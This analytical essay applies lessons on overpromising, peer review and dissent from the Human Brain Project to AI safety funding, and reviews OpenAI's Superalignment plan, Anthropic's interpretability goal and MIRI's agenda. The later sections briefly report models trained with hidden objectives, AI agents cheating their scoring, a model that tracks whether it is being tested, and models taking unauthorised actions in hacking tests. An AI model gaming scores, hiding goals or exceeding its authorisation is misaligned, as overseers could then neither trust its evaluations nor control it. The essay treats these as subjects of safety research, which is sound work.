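**Funders can discount claims by past accuracy.** In the model above, the right discount depends on how large the errors usually are. A claim of 2 with an error variance of 1 is worth 2 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1. A claim of 3 with an error variance of 4 is worth 3 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.6, so the funder should prefer the smaller claim. Britain's transport department has used a version of this since 2004. Based on earlier railways, planners of a new one had to add 40% to their estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to have an 80% chance. The method helps, but its estimates can still be far too low. The promoters of Edinburgh's tram line estimated £320 million, a reviewer using past projects suggested £400 million,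 and the city paid £776 million for a shorter line.

Research funders have few completed projects to learn from, especially in a field as young as AI safety. *FET Flagships* (Carrozza, Brogren and colleagues, 2017), an interim evaluation for the European Commission, concluded that a Flagship's objectives should be achievable. That is sensible, but reviewers need a way to tell which objectives are achievable. A funder could start by recording every claim that applicants attach a date to, and later checking whether it came true. It could then discount applicants' new claims according to their records, and apply the average discount for the field to newcomers.

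**Attach probabilities to claims.** A funder can ask applicants how likely each result is and score the answers later with the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if it doesn't). If the true chance is p and the applicant states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The expected penalty is smallest when the stated probability, q, equals the probability the person believes, p, so people do best by stating what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 10% but states 90% can expect a penalty of 0.73, compared with 0.09 for stating 10%.

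The best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that IARPA ran between 2011 and 2015, in which thousands of volunteers predicted political and economic events. Some people were consistently more accurate than others, and about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly a tenth. But most of the questions had answers within a year, and a single result after ten years is very weak evidence of whether a forecaster was honest. A bad score would also matter little to an applicant who had already won a billion euros. This remedy would work best for near-term claims, if the scores count in the next application.

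Reviewers should have no stake in the projects they judge. Modic and Feldman point out that Markram sat on the Commission's advisory group on computing in 2009, when the group published two reports suggesting brain-related research as a direction for large projects. This doesn't mean he influenced the scoring, and the Commission insists that scientific excellence decided the contest. But critics called the selection secretive, and the appearance of a conflict would have been easy to avoid.

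Excluding everyone with an interest in the field from funding reviews would go too far. Danielle Li, an economist who studied NIH grant decisions in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), found that reviewers favoured work related to their own but were also better at judging its quality. Excluding them would have removed their bias, but the loss of their knowledge would have roughly cancelled the benefit. A reasonable compromise is to have specialists, including hostile ones, write assessments and leave the decision to people who won't receive any of the money.

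**Funders can use a partial lottery**, in which reviewers reject the weak proposals and chance decides among the strong ones. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded some grants this way since 2013, and since 2021 the Swiss National Science Foundation has drawn lots when its panels can't separate proposals. The argument for lotteries is that reviewers often disagree. When Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications that had all eventually won funding, they found almost no agreement about which were best.

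A lottery limits the reward for exaggeration, because a claim only has to be good enough to enter the draw. But it can also pick a weaker project. If the funder in the model drew lots among the top three of its six honest proposals, the winner's average value would fall from 0.90 to about 0.50. That is a large loss in a contest for two enormous prizes. Lotteries make more sense for many small grants, where reviewers are often choosing between proposals of nearly equal merit. Existing schemes have mostly reported on fairness, cost and who applies, so the idea that applicants would promise less is still a guess.

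**Stating what the project will not do** is the easiest remedy and has the least direct evidence. The closest parallel is in medicine, where researchers now have to register the main outcome of a clinical trial in advance. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large American heart-disease trials. Of the 30 published before registration became standard in 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. The drop suggests that people claim less when they have to commit themselves in writing, though other things changed over those years, and registering a goal isn't the same as ruling one out.

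One sentence would have been enough to restrain the hype around the Human Brain Project: "We do not expect to simulate a whole human brain, cell by cell, by 2023." Markram could hardly have signed it without retracting his public promise, and Commission officials would have had to notice that it contradicted their own description of the project. But a team that volunteered such a statement might have lost to one that didn't, so the funder would need to require it from every finalist and include the winner's statement in the award announcement.

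## How was scientific dissent handled, and what would handle it better?

Theorists objected to the Human Brain Project's plans in 2011, two years before it began. The project did not formally change course until 2015, after hundreds of scientists had threatened to boycott it. The critics turned out to be mostly right, so the delay was expensive.

### From walkout to open letter

The first critics left quietly. Germany's Bernstein centres walked out over Markram's roadmap and, according to Frégnac, so did the Gatsby unit in London, another leading centre for theoretical neuroscience. Other sceptics stayed, including Frégnac and Laurent, who say in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (2014) that they joined despite disagreeing with parts of the plan and with some of the promises used to sell it. They explain that they didn't expect such an opportunity to come again and trusted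 that everyone would work out the details together.

In early 2014, a few months after the launch, the partners began planning the second phase. Three executives ran the project: Markram, the neuroscientist Richard Frackowiak and the physicist Karlheinz Meier. At the end of May they decided to cut cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as decision-making. Stanislas Dehaene, who led that work, withdrew on 30 May, and 18 laboratories left the project. Dehaene complained of bureaucracy and a lack of "transparent democratic reviewing", according to Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan*, but did not sign the protest letter that followed.

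The neuroscientists Zachary Mainen, in Lisbon, and Alexandre Pouget, in Geneva, coordinated that letter, the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*, and sent it on 7 July 2014. The signatories wanted an independent panel to review both the science and the management. They asked the Commission to name the panel's members, publish its findings and make its recommendations binding (full text in Castano, 2014, *Human European Brain Project*). If the Commission refused, they wanted the project's money to go to ordinary research grants. They also pledged not to apply for "partnering projects", through which national funders were supposed to supply about half the budget.

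The letter had about 155 signatures when it reached the Commission and 517 three days later, according to Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014). Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014) reports that more than 700 scientists and students had signed by 24 July. The total eventually passed 800.

The project's members said they were "saddened" by the letter and invited the signatories to a scientific discussion, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. Markram also accepted a proposal from the project's advisory boards to elect a chair who didn't lead a subproject and to limit executive terms to three years. Mainen thought these changes missed the point because the project would still not represent its members or neuroscientists in general.

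Robert Madelin, the Commission official responsible for its digital programmes, replied on 18 July. He welcomed the debate and promised that experts would look at the project's governance, but he said the project's exact scope was "a matter for the project itself", which left that decision to the people the signatories were complaining about.

### The mediation

The Human Brain Project's own board of directors almost certainly set up the mediation committee, though sources disagree. In slides for its funders, the Human Brain Project (2015) states that the board launched the process in October 2014. Pipa and colleagues also name the board but date the launch to September. Mainen, who had no reason to flatter the board, called the mediation "organised by the project" in Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* (2015). Research Professional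 News instead credits the European Commission, and Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* credits Markram. The Commission ran a separate review at about the same time, which probably explains the confusion.

The committee published its report in March 2015, on the 19th according to Research Professional News. Pipa and colleagues and the project's slides give the date as March 2014, but this must be a mistake, because the report followed the open letter, which came out in July 2014.

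Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich research centre, chaired the committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project. All but two members agreed with the critics on nearly every point. Not all of the members were neutral: Peter Dayan had signed the letter and directed the Gatsby unit, and Andreas Herz had helped build the Bernstein network. But the Commission's reviewers, working separately, raised several of the same concerns. They told the project to make its decisions more transparent and to avoid "creating unrealistic expectations", according to Grant in *Human Brain Project Reviewed*.

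The mediators were blunter about governance. Markram chaired all the decision-making bodies, sat on all the advisory boards he reported to, and appointed the management team. With two other scientists, he controlled the board that distributed money among 112 institutions, and some of that money went to board members' own projects.

The mediators called whole-brain simulation premature. They wanted the project to build research tools and test them on specific problems, such as how animals find their way around. Most of the project's directors disliked this advice because they feared it would turn a "visionary project into an average one", according to *Human Brain Project Needs a Rethink* (2015), a *Nature* editorial reprinted in *Scientific American*.

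They conceded faster on governance. On 26 February, before the report came out, the board voted to disband the three-person executive (*Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project*, Physics Today, 2015). A 22-member board took over its powers. In *HBP update* (2016), Ebell, the project's new executive director, later called the challenges of that period "existential".

### What the project changed

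Pipa and colleagues list six scientific recommendations from the mediators and say the project responded to them "in full". That is too generous.

| Recommendation | What the project did |
|---|---|
| Set concrete, achievable long-term objectives | Only partly at first: the agreement of autumn 2015 still included faithful reconstructions of mouse and human brains |
| Concentrate on fewer activities | Partly: it chose four brain functions to start with, but kept twelve subprojects |
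| Build complementary models at several scales, with computing platforms to run them | Largely, but mostly in the later phases |
| Bring back cognitive and systems neuroscience | Yes, starting with four new projects in 2015 |
| Spend part of the budget on open calls for outside groups | Yes, starting with €8.9 million |
| Sharpen the mission and communicate it faithfully | Partly: slides from September 2015 still listed a working simulation of the brain |

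The four brain functions were memory, the sleep–wake cycle, visual processing and consciousness, according to Scientific American's *Troubled Billion-Euro Brain Project Secures Another 3 Years' Funding*. This is narrower than studying the whole brain, but consciousness alone could occupy a megaproject. The mediators also wanted the project to allow research on monkeys and other primates, and Frégnac says the project later relaxed its rule against this.

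The project substantially reformed its governance. It asked the heads of large scientific organisations, including CERN and the European Space Agency, to help design a new structure. Every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for money every two years. The scientific leadership later moved from Lausanne to Jülich. But the arguments continued. Ebell resigned in August 2018, partly over "differences of opinion on governance", according to BioCentury's *Management tracks* (2018).

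### Who was right?

The critics doubted that the project's goal was achievable, and they also objected to how the project was run. Either complaint could have been right without the other.

The critics' main scientific objection was that large simulations make little sense unless data constrain them and researchers use them to test precise hypotheses. Frégnac and Laurent pointed out in 2014 that the project had neither a detailed wiring map nor a biological hypothesis to test. The promised simulation never appeared, which supports their objection. The critics also seem to have been right about cognitive neuroscience. Pipa and colleagues describe its return to the project as a key change, but the project made that change under pressure, so it isn't independent proof that the critics were right.

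The critics were less accurate about infrastructure. Frégnac and Laurent complained that the project was becoming "an expensive database-management project", but its atlas and shared computing tools turned out to be among its most useful products. Mainen and Dayan, however, supported building such tools. Many neuroscientists also feared that the project would take money from basic research. Madelin replied that it used none of the money set aside for the European Research Council, which funds individual investigators. But nobody knows what the Commission would have funded instead, so the project may still have displaced basic research.

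The complaints about governance held up best. Two separate reviews confirmed them within nine months. The directors could also accept these complaints more easily, because they could change the committees without giving up the simulation, which they considered the project's "unique selling point". The executive was gone by spring 2015, but the simulation stayed in official documents for years.

Markram told *Science|Business* that every big science project has had a rebellion, and he compared his critics to the opponents of relativity and the genome project. He said the Commission had judged the open-call proposals purely on merit, and suggested that some applicants were upset about being rejected, since only about 5% of the 400 had succeeded. He told *Nature* that complaints about transparency were "entirely groundless" and came from a minority of the project's members. But he conceded that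 the signatories included excellent scientists with "some valid concerns". Years later, according to *Scientific American*, he said that some neuroscientists had not been ready to unite behind a single vision.

The comparison with relativity is weak. If good and bad projects both provoke rebellions, a rebellion is no evidence either way, and people have to look at the objections themselves. The point about open calls is fair, but it doesn't address the mediators' concern about how the leaders divided money within the consortium. Markram was probably right that money motivated some of his critics, who had proposed moving the budget to grants they could apply for. The executive had similar interests. Meier told *Nature* that his computing section was happy with the project, but he was one of the three people in charge, and the new plan favoured computing.

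### Why it took a revolt

A laboratory head inside the project who thought in spring 2014 that the plan was wrong could complain to the executive, but it had written the plan and had a large say in her funding. She could go to an advisory board, but Markram sat on it. She could write to the Commission, but it considered the scope the project's own business and kept its reviewers' names secret. She could resign, as Dehaene did, but she would lose her funding and her influence. Frégnac and Laurent doubted that all the partners had been able to read the 180-page draft, so she might not even have seen the plan.

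Scientists outside the project also had funding to lose. National funders were expected to provide around €50 million a year for partnering projects, and a scientist who won such a grant would still need approval from the project's management to join. Anyone who pledged to boycott the scheme was giving up a chance at that money. Many of the early signatories ran institutes or held senior posts and could probably take that risk, but a young researcher on a two-year contract with the project could not.

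The threat worked partly because the project needed its critics' data and grants. Without them, its databases might stay empty and it would lose half its budget. According to Research Professional News, the mediators warned that national agencies were reluctant to become partners. The boycott may have contributed to the eventual shortfall in partners' funding, although the agencies also had other demands on their budgets.

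AI safety researchers would find it harder to organise such a revolt. The neuroscientists had support from universities and national research councils. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving dominates philanthropic funding, so a researcher who thinks its largest grant is a mistake may also be hoping for a grant from it. Researchers at AI companies similarly depend on their employers, and several who criticised OpenAI's approach to safety in 2024 did so only after resigning. A lack of public criticism is therefore poor evidence that researchers agree.

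### Money for rival approaches

A funder can make dissent easier by reserving part of a programme's budget for people who think its main approach is wrong. The Human Brain Project did something like this in 2015, when it opened €8.9 million, a tenth of its next grant, to new groups in cognitive and systems neuroscience. Doing so from the start might have given the theorists a reason to stay.

Even a small reserve can be worthwhile. Suppose the main approach has a 20% chance of working with the whole budget and a 19% chance with nine-tenths of it. A rival has a 5% chance with the remaining tenth. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

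1 − (0.81 × 0.95) ≈ 23%.

But if the rival can work only when the main approach does, the chance stays at 19%, and the funder would have done better to spend everything on the main approach. So the reserve should go to researchers who reject the assumption the programme depends on. Funding a slightly different version of the same simulation would not have helped the Human Brain Project much.

The leaders of the main programme shouldn't choose the rivals, because they have an incentive to pick weak or friendly ones. Frégnac and Laurent suggested a more radical separation, with the Commission splitting the project into a technology programme and an independent neuroscience programme. That would have protected the neuroscientists but given up the collaboration between the two fields that had attracted many of them.

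In AI safety, 2% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to spend in 2026 would be $20 million. A panel whose members don't depend on the foundation could award that money to researchers who want to test the foundation's favourite research agendas or pursue alternatives. The grants would need to run for several years, and the foundation's staff should have no say in renewing them. Otherwise critics would still have to worry about offending their funder. Enough qualified panel members would be hard to find in such a small field, though academic computer scientists and people from other safety-critical industries could fill some places.

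### Published minority reports

Funders could also publish reviewers' reasons for disagreeing with a decision. The physicist Richard Feynman showed how useful this can be when he served on the official inquiry into the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*. He threatened to take his name off the inquiry's report unless it included his own appendix, which said that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

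If the Commission had published any objections that its reviewers raised to the Human Brain Project in 2013, outsiders could have asked about them before the consortium spent its first €54 million. Instead it kept even the names of the 25 experts secret, arguing that naming them could have "repercussions on the personal and professional life of the experts". That worry is reasonable, especially in a field where reviewers may later apply for funding themselves, but a funder can publish objections without naming the reviewers who raised them.

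This remedy would cost AI safety funders little. For any grant above, say, $10 million, a funder could pay someone outside its circle of grantees to write the best case against the grant, and publish that case alongside the announcement. This would add a week or two, which even a funder in a hurry can usually spare. The funder could leave out details that might help someone misuse an AI system. The main danger is that critics end up writing mild objections that nobody reads. To prevent this, the critic could name one result that would show the grant was a mistake, and the funder could later report whether it occurred.

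### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and write down each side's predictions beforehand. Dehaene took part in one of the largest, which tested two theories of consciousness. The Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* in April 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

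According to Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes aware of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex is central to this process. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a network affect one another. Its supporters locate consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain.

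The supporters of both theories agreed on the experiment, the predictions and how to interpret the possible results. Researchers who weren't committed to either theory collected and analysed the data. They showed 256 people images such as faces, objects and letters for between half a second and one and a half seconds, and recorded their brain activity with three different methods. The theories made different predictions on three points:

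| | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the image? | Prefrontal cortex must carry it | The back of the brain is enough | Found in both, but the prefrontal cortex lacked some details |
| How does activity follow the image over time? | A burst when it appears and another when it vanishes | Activity lasts as long as the image | Some areas at the back stayed active; the second burst was mostly missing |
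| Which areas synchronise? | Frontal and visual areas, briefly | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | Some frontal–visual synchrony; no lasting synchrony at the back |

Both theories failed on something important, but neither side gave up its theory. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who popularised the method, had warned that people in these collaborations rarely change their minds.

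The researchers announced early results in June 2023, and some of the press coverage described integrated information theory as a leading theory of consciousness. That September, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment had tested some of its supporters' predictions but not the core of the theory. Other researchers, including some who doubted the theory, thought the word "pseudoscience" was unfair and would damage the field. The collaboration's careful design didn't prevent a public dispute, but outsiders now have an agreed list of predictions that failed, which neuroscientists never had for Markram's simulation.

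Designers should test claims that must be true for a theory to hold. If Markram and the Bernstein theorists had tried to agree on such a test for the brain simulation and failed, the Commission would have learned something useful before it paid.

AI safety researchers have tried a version of this. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group changed its estimate much, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The institute has received large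 grants from Coefficient Giving. This doesn't discredit the result, but it shows how hard it is to find a referee with separate funding.

Narrower disputes should be easier to settle. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth had much less access to the model. A funder could turn this kind of blind test into an adversarial collaboration. Supporters and critics of an interpretability method would agree on how many hidden goals it must find and how far it must outperform simply questioning the model. An outside laboratory would train the models and keep the answers secret. The consciousness experiment took about seven years from planning to publication, but a test like this could take months, because researchers can make as many models as they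 need and know what they hid in each one.

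## What have AI safety agendas promised, and what became of the promises?

Some AI safety researchers have made promises nearly as bold as Markram's. In 2023 OpenAI announced a four-year effort to solve the main problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive set a goal of being able to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027 by examining their internals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, spent years developing the theory it thought the builders of safe AI would need, until its leaders lost hope in their main project.

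Nobody has met any of these goals so far, but the reasons differ. OpenAI's team apparently never got the computing power the company had promised, whereas MIRI fell short despite getting the money it asked for. Anthropic still has some time left. These are three famous cases from a field that also includes Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, so they can't show how AI safety research usually turns out.

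### OpenAI's four-year plan

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Companies train their models partly by having people rate the answers, which stops working once a model's output is too complicated for people to judge. OpenAI admitted that it had no replacement for this method.

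The team didn't plan to align a superintelligence directly. It wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use a huge amount of computing power to scale up that system's work. First it had to align the automated researcher itself, in three steps:

1. **Train it on work that people can't easily grade.** Other AI systems would help people find mistakes, and the team would study how training on tasks people can check affects behaviour on tasks they can't.
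2. **Check the result.** The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. **Test the checks.** Researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their methods caught the worst ones.

In an interview that summer, Leike said that nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than people, but that aligning the next generation of models was a much easier problem. If each generation helps to align the next, people might never have to align a vastly smarter system by themselves. But mistakes could accumulate. If there were ten handovers, each with an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance of all ten going well would be only about 60%.

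OpenAI was more candid than Markram had been, calling its goal "incredibly ambitious" and saying it might fail. In a footnote, it said that to succeed, the team would have to produce evidence and arguments that convinced machine-learning and safety researchers. The Human Brain Project never had a test that clear for its simulation. But OpenAI gave no odds, named no judges and set no milestones, so an outsider couldn't have told after a year whether the team was on schedule. The four-year deadline seems to have rested on little more than promising early experiments.

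### Weak teachers and strong students

In December 2023, the team published its best-known experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The team wanted to know whether people could supervise a model smarter than themselves. No such model existed, so they had a weak AI model teach a stronger one.

They first trained the weak model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained the strong model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, which showed the best it could do. Their measure was the share of the gap that the student closed:

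performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (best possible − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the teacher and the copy, or half the gap. A student that only reproduced its teacher's answers would recover none of it.

On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. GPT-4 had evidently learned more than its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues think the reason is that a strong model already understands the task, so the weak labels only have to show it which task is wanted.

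They then changed the training to partly reward the student for confident answers, even when it disagreed with its teacher. This raised the recovered share to nearly 80%. But no method worked well on every task. Results were worst when the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, where ordinary training usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. This was also the test closest to real alignment work, because companies use models that predict people's preferences to train their chatbots.

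Burns and colleagues also list two ways the experiment may be too easy. The strong model was trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well, but a superhuman model won't have been trained on any text by superhuman authors. Future models may also be very good at imitating people, and so more likely to copy their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues called their methods a proof of concept and didn't recommend using them yet, which fairly describes what they had achieved in five months.

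### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI backed the plan with a pledge of compute, which it worded in two ways. At the top of the announcement, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Further down, it spread the same 20% "over the next four years" and said many teams would contribute.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a *Fortune* article (Kahn, 2024), draws on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, all of whom said the team never got anything close to 20%. One said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the figure, and gave three possible readings. The table shows what each would have meant as a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. The third reading assumes 1% in each of the first three years.

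| Reading | First year | Four years together |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 80% of one year's capacity |
| 5% every year | 5% | 20% of one year's capacity |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1% | 20% of one year's capacity |

On the third reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years and still claimed to be keeping its promise. Even on the first, a fixed amount would have become a shrinking share of the company's compute as it bought more chips.

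According to Kahn, the team's computing budget came up for review every quarter, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more capacity. Most of the people interviewed said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and the staff forced Altman's return, though one said it had been a problem from the start. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team after a little over ten months, moving the remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

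The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. But Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the sources' account. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing, which may have been sensible but wasn't the research OpenAI had promised to pay for.

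### Automated alignment research in 2026

Leike joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI, and Anthropic has since pursued the idea of an automated alignment researcher. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, describes an experiment on a pair of small models. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving existing weak-to-strong methods and recovered 23% of the gap. AI agents then worked on the same problem for five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

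The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Each had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, and they could share ideas in a forum and submit their methods for scoring. This is impressive and close to what OpenAI had in mind in 2023. However, the gains vanished in production, according to The Decoder's headline. The agents also found unexpected ways to cheat the scoring.

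Anthropic concludes that automated research is already practical when a score can show which method is better, and that the hard part is now designing good scores. In August it published a follow-up, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, in which Claude trained models to do better on public tests of problems such as deception and flattery. Claude's best method for reducing deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and beat ideas from experienced researchers.

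AI agents can now do some alignment research better and more cheaply than people. It is still unclear whether they can do the part that nobody knows how to score. For example, an agent might find a method that makes a model look honest on every available test, but researchers would still have to decide whether the model was honest.

OpenAI's four years run out in July 2027. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI companies were racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence. Anthropic's alignment lead then conceded that the company had no clear solution for aligning such systems, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Around the same time, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun training a model much more powerful than any it had released. The systems that the Superalignment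 team was meant to prepare for seem to be arriving sooner than a way to align them.

### Anthropic's target for 2027

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed by 2027 to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems."

Amodei hopes researchers will eventually be able to give a model something like a medical scan that has a high chance of revealing whether the model tends to lie or seek power, or can be tricked into giving dangerous answers. He said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach that point within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's 2027 goal sounds very similar but comes at least three years sooner. Either the goal is less demanding than the scan, or Anthropic was aiming to go much faster than Amodei expected. He didn't explain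 which.

Researchers can't simply read a model's neurons one at a time, because most of them respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which researchers call superposition. To untangle them, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders. These are small additional networks that translate the activity of the neurons into a much longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at once, and then rebuild the original activity from the list. In a common version, training reduces the sum

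(rebuilding error)² + λ × (total activity of the features).

The first term penalises the network for losing information, and the second for using too many features. The number λ sets the balance between them. If the method works, each feature stands for one concept that a person can recognise.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, including one for music that expresses discontent. But Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, so 30 million would be about 3% of them. Anthropic's researchers also traced how features affect one another. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". The researchers gained satisfying insight from this kind of tracing for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

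Anthropic has not published a budget for this work, but VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* reports that Anthropic took part in a $50 million investment in Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability.

### DeepMind changes course

In March 2025, a month before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. The team had tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including ones disguised in ways that weren't in the detector's training data.

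They compared the autoencoders with a much simpler linear probe, which gives each neuron's activity a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar disguises. Detectors built from a modest number of autoencoder features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

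In December 2025 the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader change. The team had largely stopped trying to work out everything a model does. It now preferred to start from a specific safety problem, try the simplest method that might solve it, and measure whether it helped.

The result counts against sparse autoencoders, one popular interpretability method, on a type of task where a simpler method was available. It doesn't show that interpretability had failed, because the simpler method, a linear probe, also reads a model's internals, and the DeepMind probe worked very well. But a probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is supposed to find, so it can't be trained to find a problem that nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders were attractive because they might reveal such problems, and a test on harmful requests doesn't show whether they can.

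Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, once held a stronger hope, that interpretability was a realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. He criticised that hope in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, written in a personal capacity. He now thinks interpretability will be one useful layer of protection among several, because the tools miss too much and nobody can prove that a model contains nothing dangerous. Nanda first presented his piece as a reply to Amodei, but corrected this after rereading Amodei's essay and finding that it claimed less than he had thought.

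### Is the 2027 target within reach?

The best evidence in favour is that researchers now use interpretability to investigate real models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers found internal signals that seemed to track whether the model thought it was being tested. When they suppressed some of these signals, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. They could hardly have learned this from the model's answers alone, and it matters because a model that recognises tests can pass them without being safe.

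The main evidence against the target is that questioning a model often works better than examining its internals. In AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with deliberately hidden problems, an AI investigator had the most success with tools that did not look inside the model. In its own August report, Anthropic measures alignment failures with benchmarks and Petri, a tool that tests how a model behaves in conversation.

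Serious problems also still show up in models' behaviour. Fortune reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training in 2026 while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions during tests of their hacking abilities. This is only weak evidence about interpretability, because a tool might have flagged the problem if somebody had used it on those models in time.

Even "by 2027" is ambiguous. If it means the start of the year, Anthropic has less than a month left, and if it means the end, about a year. "Most model problems" is harder to measure, because researchers don't know how many problems an ordinary model has. They can hide 100 problems in a set of models and count how many a tool finds, but they can't calculate what share of an ordinary model's problems it misses. "Reliably" doesn't specify how many false alarms would be acceptable.

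Anthropic will probably miss the target on a strict reading. Under the original wording, a company could declare success by choosing a set of known problems on which its tools do well. Anthropic has not done that, and it could still say what the target means before the deadline.

### MIRI's mathematical agenda

MIRI's approach was almost the opposite of OpenAI's. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) deliberately chose problems they thought people could not safely hand over to machines. They argued that if an AI system has an incentive to deceive its programmers, the programmers can't trust it to design a system without that incentive.

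They wanted to understand in principle what a reliable AI system would be doing, before anyone knew how to build one. Their precedent was computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches through every possible sequence of moves. No computer could do this, but programmers could see from his description what their practical shortcuts were approximating.

One problem MIRI worked on was how to reason about mathematical facts before having time to work them out. A sensible person who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi would say there is about a 10% chance that it is 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, and the digit follows from the definition of pi.

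In 2016 MIRI's researchers published logical induction, a solution to the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. They treated probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on the statements, and showed how to set the prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The method is far too slow to use, but according to *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), nobody had been able to write down any theory of this kind a few years earlier.

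The 2014 agenda promised little. It proposed research that was expected to make safe systems easier to design, whether those systems came in ten years or a hundred. It didn't specify a deadline or how much easier the design would become, so it didn't overpromise, but its claim was also very hard to test.

In 2016, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, asked eight academics and four technical advisers to assess MIRI's recent work, and one of its staff spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Most reviewers found the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one notable exception. The funder compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed whether or not it had made progress. If that was true, the funder had no obvious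 way to tell whether MIRI had made progress.

The advisers also agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks, led to transformative AI within twenty years. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems use deep learning, so this looks like the best of their judgements. The advisers weren't entirely neutral, since two of the four, Amodei and Chris Olah, later helped to found Anthropic and make interpretability central to it.

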